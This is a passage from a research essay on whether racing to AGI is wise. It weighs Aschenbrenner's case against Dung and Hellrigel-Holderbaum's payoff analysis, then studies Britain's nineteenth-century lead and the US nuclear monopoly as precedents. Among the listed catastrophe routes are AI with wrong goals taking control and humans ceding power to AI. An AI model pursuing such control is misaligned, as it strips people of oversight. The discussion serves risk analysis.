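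The nuclear precedent is weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. He cites the bargain in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty containing that bargain dates from 1968, almost two decades after the United States lost its monopoly, and the Soviet Union helped write it. The treaty is better evidence that two rivals can agree to keep a weapon from other countries than that a country with a commanding lead can make its main rival give one up.

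### Whether racing is worth the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests, even if it expects to win. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes control.
- The people who control AI misuse it.
- A country that is falling behind starts a war.
- A series of smaller shocks breaks down society.
- People gradually hand power to AI until they can't take it back.

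Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the first problem. The others also need laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create no matter how clever AI becomes.

Advocates reply that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to control it, and that AI could do much of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a developer that can't stop. Aschenbrenner would agree, since he wants a lead so that there is time to stop. The two sides disagree about whether a country that has spent years learning to go faster would be able to stop when it needed to.

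They model the choice as a game between two countries, A and B, and adjust A's payoffs in two steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome | Payoff to A, as advocates of racing see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

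The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, A gets 3 whether or not it races if B holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But A still never does worse by racing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing too instead of 0. Even slight doubt that B will hold back would therefore be enough to make A race.

Their case therefore also depends on cooperation having benefits of its own and on B being less likely to race if A holds back. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, A should hold back whenever it thought B was more than 50% likely to do the same. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

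Advocates could avoid many of these objections by separating two ways of widening a country's lead that usually go together, speeding up its own development and slowing its rival's. After DeepSeek's success, several analysts cited in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argued for tighter export controls on China and against speeding up American development. The United States could gain time by enforcing those controls and protecting its models from theft, while still making its own companies go carefully. But China might see the controls as an attempt to keep it weak, and the plan would still depend on an American government willing to use the time.

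## How Britain used its industrial and naval lead

Britain is the best historical example of a country that kept a long technological lead over its rivals. It industrialised first, and according to the Churchill Archives Centre its navy had no serious rival for about a century after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. In that time its governments had to decide how hard to try to keep the lead and what to do with it.

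### How big the lead was

The usual figures for world manufacturing come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Paul Kennedy used them in his 1987 book on the great powers, and kwharbaugh (2005), in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, copied out the tables. They give these shares of world output, in percent:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 |
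| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 29.8 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 | not given |

Britain's share grew twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, but it never reached a quarter in these figures. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had by 1913. Some estimates are higher. RSU's *World Capitalism*, a university lecture slide, puts Britain at 32% of world industrial production in 1870.

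Britain was much further ahead in the newest industries. In the middle of the century it produced perhaps two-thirds of the world's coal, half its iron and five-sevenths of its steel, according to The Victorian Web. Bairoch's estimates of industrial development per person, reproduced by the textbook publisher Macmillan, put Britain in 1860 at more than twice the level of Belgium, which came second, and three times that of the United States. But by 1870 American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones, according to Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain*. That fits Ding's argument that the Americans gained more by spreading machine tools widely than the British did by inventing them.

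The naval lead lasted longer, though it was never entirely safe. Napoleon Guide's *Napoleonic Naval Balance* counts more than 100 British ships of the line, the largest warships of the time, against 34 French ones in 1807. By 1813 the French had 80 and were building another 35, while the British still had about 100.

### Keeping the lead

For more than a century Parliament tried to keep industrial technology in the country by law. A statute of the 1690s banned the export of frames for knitting stockings, and one of 1718 restricted the emigration of skilled workers. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists further acts up to 1799 that covered textiles, metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned readers that the ban on exporting machines included their parts, models and plans. A ship's captain who knowingly carried prohibited tools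 faced a fine of £100.

The laws could not keep all of the technology in Britain, because much of it was in people's heads. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had managed machinery in an English cotton mill, left for the United States disguised as a farm labourer and built similar machines there from memory. Jeremy also quotes a letter written from Boston in 1817 by Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who had got his tools out of England. When American customs officers asked how he had left without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line from a satirical poem, which says that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

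The emigration laws could even keep skilled workers abroad. In 1824 a parliamentary committee found that many British artisans wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished if they did. The committee called the laws "unjust and impolitic", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, and Parliament repealed them that year.

The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843 because many manufacturers feared foreign competition. In 1826 the trade minister, William Huskisson, told the Commons that letting every kind of machine go abroad would cause "considerable mischief". Officials instead granted licences for some exports. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, one member of Parliament complained that skilled men were emigrating every day to build abroad the machines that Britain refused to sell. The mathematician Charles Babbage wrote in *On the Exportation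 of Machinery* that the policy sacrificed the machine makers to other manufacturers.

William Gladstone, by then the trade minister, gave the fullest account of the failure when he moved the repeal. According to Hansard, he said smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized some, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners could buy them back for very little and export them after all. The list of banned machines was also out of date and left out many of the newest.

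By Gladstone's figures, the value of the ban had shrunk. When foreign manufacturers had to rely on smuggled British machines, they paid about 50% more for machinery than their British competitors. Once the Belgians were making machines of the same quality, the difference fell to 20% to 30%. Transport and import duties would add 20% to 25% to the price of a legally exported British machine, so repeal would save the foreign buyer only 5% to 10%. Since machinery made up about 5% of the value of the finished goods, repeal would make foreign goods at most half a percent cheaper.

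Meanwhile the ban helped Britain's rivals in machine-making. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusual year. English machine makers told him that firms in Zurich had given up making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules. Gladstone and the machine makers wanted repeal, so they had reason to choose the most striking examples. But Jeremy's research in the Board of Trade's records supports them. He finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

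The bans probably slowed some competitors while Britain was the only source of good machines, since a 50% surcharge is a serious handicap. But Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising for decades after the repeal, so openness did not quickly end its lead.

Britain kept its naval lead by outspending everyone else. In 1889 the government asked Parliament for £21.5 million to build warships and adopted the "two-power standard", which required the navy to match the next two largest navies combined. George Hamilton, the minister responsible, promised that it would do so by 1894 (Hansard, *British and Foreign Navies*). *Naval Strength of England, France, and Russia*, a table from Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual* for 1893, shows that Britain had built or was building 35 first-class battleships, while France and Russia had 27 between them.

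Other countries kept building battleships despite the standard. According to Hansard (1904), Britain laid down 50 battleships between 1889 and early 1904, France 22, Russia 26 and Germany 27. Germany and Russia together had started three more than Britain. Britain still had the largest fleet, but its margin would have been hard to maintain if Japan had not destroyed most of the Russian navy in 1904 and 1905.

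### Using it on weaker peoples

British merchants sold large amounts of Indian opium in China, where it was illegal. In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. In response, Britain sent 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 soldiers the next year. Gladstone, then in opposition, condemned the war as unjust, but the government survived a vote on its China policy by 271 to 262.

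Steamships let the British fight far inland. Sailing warships could control the coast, but they struggled in rivers, where they depended on the wind and ran aground in shallow water. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company, needed less than two metres of water and could move against wind and current. It helped destroy a fleet of Chinese war junks near Canton in January 1841. In 1842 steamers towed the big sailing ships up the Yangtze, and the British captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China then agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

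In 1830 China produced three times as many manufactured goods as Britain, nearly all of them by hand. Its size did not help it against a small British force with better ships and guns. O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, thinks Britain fought this war and a second one in the 1850s mainly to protect the taxes its government in India collected on opium exports.

Technology mattered less in India, where local rulers had muskets and cannon much like those of the British. The East India Company conquered most of the country between 1757 and 1849 with armies of mainly Indian soldiers. Indian taxpayers paid for these armies, so the conquest cost the British public very little. O'Brien notes that Britain also used these troops in wars elsewhere. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why England Slipped* says that Britain ruled its empire "on the cheap" until the end of the nineteenth century.

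The gap in weapons was widest in Africa. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. But the British sometimes misjudged their opponents. A Zulu army killed more than 1,300 soldiers on the British side at Isandlwana in 1879. In 1899, Britain went to war with the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent who had modern rifles. Winning took nearly three years and more than £200 million, and tens of thousands of Boer and African civilians died in British camps.

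Britain could control a country without conquering it. In their 1953 article "The Imperialism of Free Trade", the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Victorian governments preferred to influence countries without annexing them, and took territory when influence failed. They pointed out that Britain had annexed New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab and Hong Kong, among other places, in the 1840s and early 1850s, when it was supposedly losing interest in empire. The historian D. C. M. Platt objected that British diplomats in Latin America were often reluctant to intervene on behalf of traders. O'Brien partly agrees with Gallagher and Robinson, writing that Britain's South American "clients" could not resist its pressure for open trade, and that gunboats could intimidate the weak Chinese, Ottoman, Japanese and Siamese governments.

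### Using it on strong states

In 1807 Britain used its navy ruthlessly against neutral Denmark, because ministers feared that Napoleon would seize the Danish fleet and use it to invade Britain. They demanded that Denmark hand over the fleet, and when the Danes refused, the British bombarded Copenhagen until the Danes surrendered 18 ships of the line. Denmark then allied itself with Napoleon. A century later, when Germany was building a large fleet, the British admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German ships. The king told him he must be mad, but many Germans feared such an attack.

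After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was much more careful in Europe. It claimed no territory across the Channel and, apart from the Crimean War against Russia, kept its army out of European wars. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had hinted that Denmark would not fight alone if attacked, but when Prussia and Austria invaded in 1864, Britain stayed out of the war.

O'Brien attributes this caution to money and geography. The war against Napoleon had left enormous debts, and Parliament would not accept high taxes again. The aristocrats who ran foreign policy feared that an expensive war would cost them their political power, and they already had a huge empire to defend. Warships could bombard a port but couldn't stop an army marching across Europe. *British Successes in 19th-Century Great Power Competition* (Johnson, Lampe and Wilson, 2023) explains that railways weakened the navy's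 influence further by making continental countries less vulnerable to blockade and letting their armies move faster.

Britain was even more accommodating towards the United States. O'Brien slightly overstates this in saying that Britain "invariably appeased Washington" in disputes over Texas, Oregon, California, Venezuela and Panama. In 1861, Britain threatened war after an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail ship, and the Americans released them. But by the 1890s the United States had the larger economy, Canada was very hard to defend, and Britain had more worrying rivals closer to home. Britain accepted American demands for arbitration of Venezuela's border with British Guiana, gave up its right to share control of a Central American canal, and agreed to equality in battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. War on the Rocks' *A Tale of Two Hegemons*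 argues that the British did not regret helping the United States to rise, but were wrong to expect it to behave as they had.

Britain treated Germany very differently, partly because Germany was building a fleet against it a few hundred miles from the British coast. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz began the programme with laws passed in 1898 and 1900. He wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's, large enough that a battle would leave the Royal Navy too weak to face any other navy. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete. The historian Sandhaus points out that this also wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

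Germany failed to take Britain's naval lead. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, brought more of its ships home and built faster. By 1914, Britain had 45 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* concludes that clear-headed people in both countries saw almost from the start that Germany would lose, but that Germany's naval leaders struggled to admit it.

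The two governments tried to limit the naval race in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, traces the meeting to a German shipping magnate and a London financier. Germany wanted a political promise before it would slow its naval building. According to a British government statement reported in *Diplomacy of 1912*, the German chancellor proposed that if either country found itself in a war it had not started, the other would observe "benevolent neutrality". British ministers feared that this would oblige them to stand aside while Germany defeated France. They offered only to promise not to attack Germany without provocation, which the chancellor rejected as worthless.

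Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, then proposed a "naval holiday", in which neither country would begin building battleships for a year. This would have preserved Britain's lead, and Germany declined. British firmness may have worked better than diplomacy. Seligmann (2024) reports in *Britannia Victorious?* that the British naval attaché in Berlin believed Britain's obvious determination had discredited the German politicians who wanted a bigger fleet. The German army was also demanding more money by then. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914.

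Britain also had an advantage in communications when the war began. British firms owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and the government had made sure key routes landed only on British territory. The blogger Reddy describes how Britain cut Germany's cables in August 1914, forcing German messages onto routes it could monitor or block. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He had sent it over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain. Its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. Reddy adds that this power faded as radio spread and other countries built their own routes.

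### What counts in Britain's favour

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, after its ships had carried about three million Africans across the Atlantic. Over the next 60 years its navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Johnson and colleagues point out that abolition also gave Britain a reason to stop its competitors' ships and deprived French colonies of labour. But self-interest can't explain the whole campaign. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for six decades, mostly because British sugar colonies lost business to rivals that still used slaves.

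Britain also opened its own markets. In the 1840s it abolished its tariffs on imported grain and the laws that favoured British shipping, and it kept its markets open even after other countries raised their tariffs again. O'Brien thinks ministers did this to solve problems at home, including a split over farm protection and famine in Ireland. Foreign exporters still benefited. He also notes that the navy did not interfere with competitors' trade in peacetime, which surprised some governments.

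### Whether Britain was a hegemon

O'Brien argues more broadly that Britain had "primacy" but was never a hegemon. He defines a hegemon as a state that dominates by force and also leads by consent, making and enforcing rules for the whole international system. He thinks only the United States has done this since Rome. At the peace conference of 1815, no European government looked to Britain for leadership, and Britain didn't offer any. The Bank of England ran a stable currency that others copied, but it never took responsibility for the world's monetary system. He thinks Britain's position depended heavily on the weakness of its defeated rivals and on other powers being occupied elsewhere. Prussia and Piedmont were unifying Germany and Italy, and Russia was expanding overland.

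Others share these doubts. Joseph Nye, in *American Hegemony or American Primacy?* (Project Syndicate), says that Britain was never as dominant as the United States later became. Lacher and Germann, in *Before Hegemony* (2012), note the criticism that nobody has shown how Britain's economic weight gave it control over relations between states. But O'Brien sets a very high standard for hegemony. If a hegemon is simply a state strong enough to set most of the rules, Britain was one at sea and along much of the Asian coast, but not on the European mainland.

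His argument also makes Britain's restraint poor evidence of how a country would treat strong rivals if it could defeat them with little loss. British leaders were cautious towards France, Germany and the United States at least partly because they had no safe alternative.

### The same demands on weak and strong states

Britain sometimes wanted the same thing from weak and strong countries, which makes it easier to compare how it treated them. To stop the slave trade, its warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850 and seized slave ships there, and Brazil soon enforced a ban. The United States refused to let the British search American ships until 1862, so slave traders flew the American flag, and Britain put up with it rather than risk a war. Tariffs followed a similar pattern. In 1855 Britain got Siam to limit its import duties to 3%, but when Germany and the United States raised theirs, British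 ministers mostly hoped to change minds by setting a good example.

Britain used force where it expected to overcome resistance easily and was careful elsewhere. The other side's strength influenced this choice more than Britain's aims did, good or bad. But its expectations could be badly wrong. In January 1842, while Britain was winning its war in China with steamers, a British army of about 4,500 soldiers retreated from Kabul through the mountains, far from any ship, and Afghan fighters destroyed almost all of it.

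## How the United States used its nuclear monopoly and its later dominance

The United States has twice been far ahead of every rival. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had the atomic bomb, and for about two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other country came close to its military power. The nuclear monopoly resembles what people fear from AI more than Britain's long lead does, because one government suddenly had a new weapon that its main rival was still trying to build. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, and the United States could have done so.

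### How strong the monopoly was

The United States had very few atomic bombs until 1949. The government kept the numbers secret until the Department of Energy (1993) released them. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but the official ones are probably more reliable because they come from the department that builds the weapons.

| Year | Bombs (official) | Total power, in kilotons of TNT | Bombs (Gartner) |
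|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

Even these bombs were hard to use. The historian David Rosenberg found that until 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, and that a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Hardly anyone knew how weak the arsenal was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the main law on atomic energy. He complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

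Under TROJAN, the war plan of the time, American bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. According to Rosenberg, the plan needed 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the United States had in 1948. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) told the heads of the American armed forces that they expected such an attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% if every bomb reached its target. In that case, it could also kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million.

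The six officers on this committee didn't think the attack would make the Soviet Union surrender. They expected most Soviet citizens to unite against the United States, which was reasonable, since the Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. They also thought Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although they would later run short of fuel. The officers still wanted the bombs ready for early use in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

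### Calls for preventive war

Many people in the United States and Britain wanted to use force, or at least threaten it, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) names the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that American planes would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

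The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, also wanted to threaten war. He proposed that the countries in favour of international control form an alliance and threaten to attack the Soviet Union unless it joined and admitted inspectors. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) reviews more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and finds that none called for an unconditional attack. In a September 1945 letter, Russell wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to establish a world empire. Until late 1947 he usually said in public that the Soviet government would probably give way.

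Russell became more pessimistic after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In a private letter (*BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*), he wrote that he did not think "the Russians will yield without war". He expected them to overrun Western Europe and send nearly all its educated people to labour camps, where most would die. Even so, he thought war would be worthwhile, but he preferred to wait a few years until the West could defend itself better.

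In November 1948, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School in London, Bertrand Russell said that war before the Soviets had the bomb would be better than war afterwards or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Zaidi and Dafoe quote an audience member who remembered him calling for an American nuclear attack, but a listener's memory is weaker evidence than Russell's own texts. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, concludes that Russell intended his threat to prevent war. That is fair for the years when he expected the threat to work, but by May 1948 he expected it to fail, so his proposal was very close to a call for war.

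The American government had no plan to start a war with the Soviet Union. Harmon and colleagues describe TROJAN as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States, although Perkins writes that TROJAN and similar plans included surprise attacks.

### The offer to give up the bomb

Officially, the United States wanted to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, completed a detailed plan for this. Its main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

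The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting uranium to weapons. It proposed a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants across several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. National power stations would get "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons, although making such fuel later proved technically impossible.

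President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch made the plan much tougher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no country should be able to veto. Private companies would keep most of the mining. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

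Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and checks later. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

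The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought because, as Acheson and others pointed out, countries could go to war against a treaty violator without a UN vote. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the Americans decided whether to continue with the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have identified targets for the American air force.

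Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted a fairer plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway reports that in August 1945 Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but Holloway thinks he mainly wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

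American leaders didn't feel much need to compromise either, because they expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have saved the talks. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) is less sure, saying that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and quoting Oppenheimer's verdict that Baruch's version was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Holloway's evidence about Stalin supports Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion. Still, the American offer was not generous, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the Soviet Union had revealed everything.

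### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations. The bomb also didn't prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or Mao Zedong's victory in China. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, lists both among the setbacks of those years, along with the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

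The blockade began in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin, which was deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In July Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima, but these planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept the blockade in place but didn't shoot down the transport planes that brought more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies to the city. He lifted it on 12 May 1949, the same day that Harmon and colleagues dated their report.

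The bomb may have helped protect the Berlin airlift by making Stalin more afraid of war. But the Soviet Union was exhausted, and Stalin had other reasons to avoid fighting the Americans. The bombers didn't end the blockade quickly, and the blockade might have succeeded if the airlift had failed.

The monopoly was more useful for defence. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe on the ground. The bomb made the American promise to defend the region more believable, and in April 1949 the United States and eleven other countries founded NATO.

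The monopoly also hurt Britain, an ally that had given its atomic research to the Manhattan Project and joined as a junior partner. The McMahon Act of 1946 ended most of this cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### Why the United States did not strike

Until 1949 the United States probably couldn't have destroyed the Soviet bomb programme from the air. It had few bombs, the Soviet atomic plants were far apart, and American planners knew too little about where to aim. A failed strike would have started a general war without removing the danger.

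Soviet armies made such a war frightening. After demobilisation they still had about 175 divisions, while Western countries had roughly 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of continental Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviets would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. They estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, or more, though they admit that these figures are crude. In effect, the threat to Western Europe protected the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons.

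Americans were also tired of war, and politicians faced strong pressure to bring soldiers home. Public support for a preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and ended the American nuclear monopoly.

American leaders' overconfidence may have helped to keep the peace. Those who expected the monopoly to last for years had little reason to start a terrible war to preserve it. Many opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. When American planes picked up radioactive dust in September 1949, some senior officials didn't want to believe the monopoly had ended, according to the Modern War Institute.

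Moral restraint is harder to measure. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. During the Berlin blockade he told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. In 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. But he had approved the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and his armed forces planned to bomb dozens of Soviet cities if war came.

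The Korean War is some evidence that Truman's reluctance to use the bomb was real. By 1952 the United States had 841 nuclear weapons and was fighting China and North Korea, which had none. It still didn't use them, so a shortage of bombs can't be the whole explanation. But Truman also had to worry about his allies and about a Soviet attack in Europe, so Korea doesn't prove that moral objections stopped him.

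His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, at least considered the question. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. He did not start one.

The United States probably held back before 1949 mainly because of the Soviet armies and because it had no reliable way to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme. Moral doubts and tiredness with war also contributed. Nobody knows whether those doubts would have been enough if victory had looked easy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises an argument by Nick Bostrom, suggests that a country able to disarm everyone without killing anybody would have far less reason to hold back.

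### Whether more nuclear weapons help a country get its way

Political scientists still argue about whether nuclear superiority helps a government coerce others. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to make another country change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed countries worked about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other countries. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are good for defence but poor for making demands, because few people believe a country would use them to win a minor dispute.

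Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed countries and reached a different conclusion. He split the crises into 52 cases, one for each side of each pair of rivals. The side with more nuclear weapons got what it wanted in just over half of its cases, compared with about 15% for the weaker side. Like Fearon, Kroenig sees a crisis as a contest in taking risks, but he thinks a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks.

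The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Sechser and Fuhrmann included threats against countries without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had them. His results therefore don't bear directly on the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949. His 52 cases are also not independent, since one side's victory usually means the other's defeat. The country with more warheads often had stronger conventional forces too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

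The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits either theory. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba. But John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. The years of American monopoly fit Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory better, because the bomb reassured allies but did not make Stalin do much.

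### After the Cold War

After 1991 the United States had no equal. Monteiro writes in *Unrest Assured* that by about 2011 the country spent 80% as much on military research and development alone as China spent on its entire armed forces. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Its wars in those years included the Gulf War of 1991, the bombing of Serbia in 1999, and the invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003.

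Monteiro argues that a world with one dominant power is not peaceful, though many scholars had expected it to be because nobody could hope to defeat that power. If the dominant country leaves a region alone, the countries there may fight one another. If it stays involved, it tends to clash with smaller countries that refuse to accommodate it and have no other great power to protect them.

A count of wars can exaggerate the change, because a short bombing campaign counts as much as a year of heavy fighting. Wars between countries were also fairly rare in this period. But other evidence supports Monteiro's view that American dominance brought more American military action. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compares the Cold War with the years after it, using records of interventions from 1776 to 2019. In an earlier paper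 from the same project, Kushi and Toft counted almost 400 American interventions. More than a quarter came after the Cold War, a period that covers about an eighth of the country's history.

The United States interfered in weaker countries even when it had a strong rival. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 70 American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, of which 64 were covert. Most of these covert attempts failed to install the government that American leaders wanted. Secrecy helped those leaders avoid a confrontation with the Soviet Union and criticism at home. After 1991 they had less need for it, and the United States openly overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq.

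Neither victory went as planned. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years of war. The invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush justified with false claims about Iraqi weapons, led to years of fighting that killed well over 100,000 civilians.

The interventions have continued. In June 2025 American bombers struck three nuclear sites in Iran. In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face trial. In February the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign against Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

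### Alliances and institutions

The United States also used its power in ways that other countries welcomed. After 1945 it helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan, gave the Philippines independence and made few territorial claims. It now has defence agreements with about 50 countries, most of which chose to join or stay. Germany and Japan became rich under its protection, and many former Soviet bloc countries asked to join NATO.

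The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in his 2001 book *After Victory* that a country that has just won a great war can make its position last by accepting limits on its own power. Institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund gave weaker countries a say in American decisions and made them less afraid that the United States would dominate or abandon them. This helps explain why its allies did not join forces against it when the Soviet Union collapsed.

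These limits were weakest when the United States badly wanted to act. It bombed Serbia in 1999 and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and opposition from France and Germany did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Even allies have had reason to worry. In January 2026 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries to make Denmark give up Greenland, though he soon withdrew the threat.

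### Countries with and without nuclear weapons

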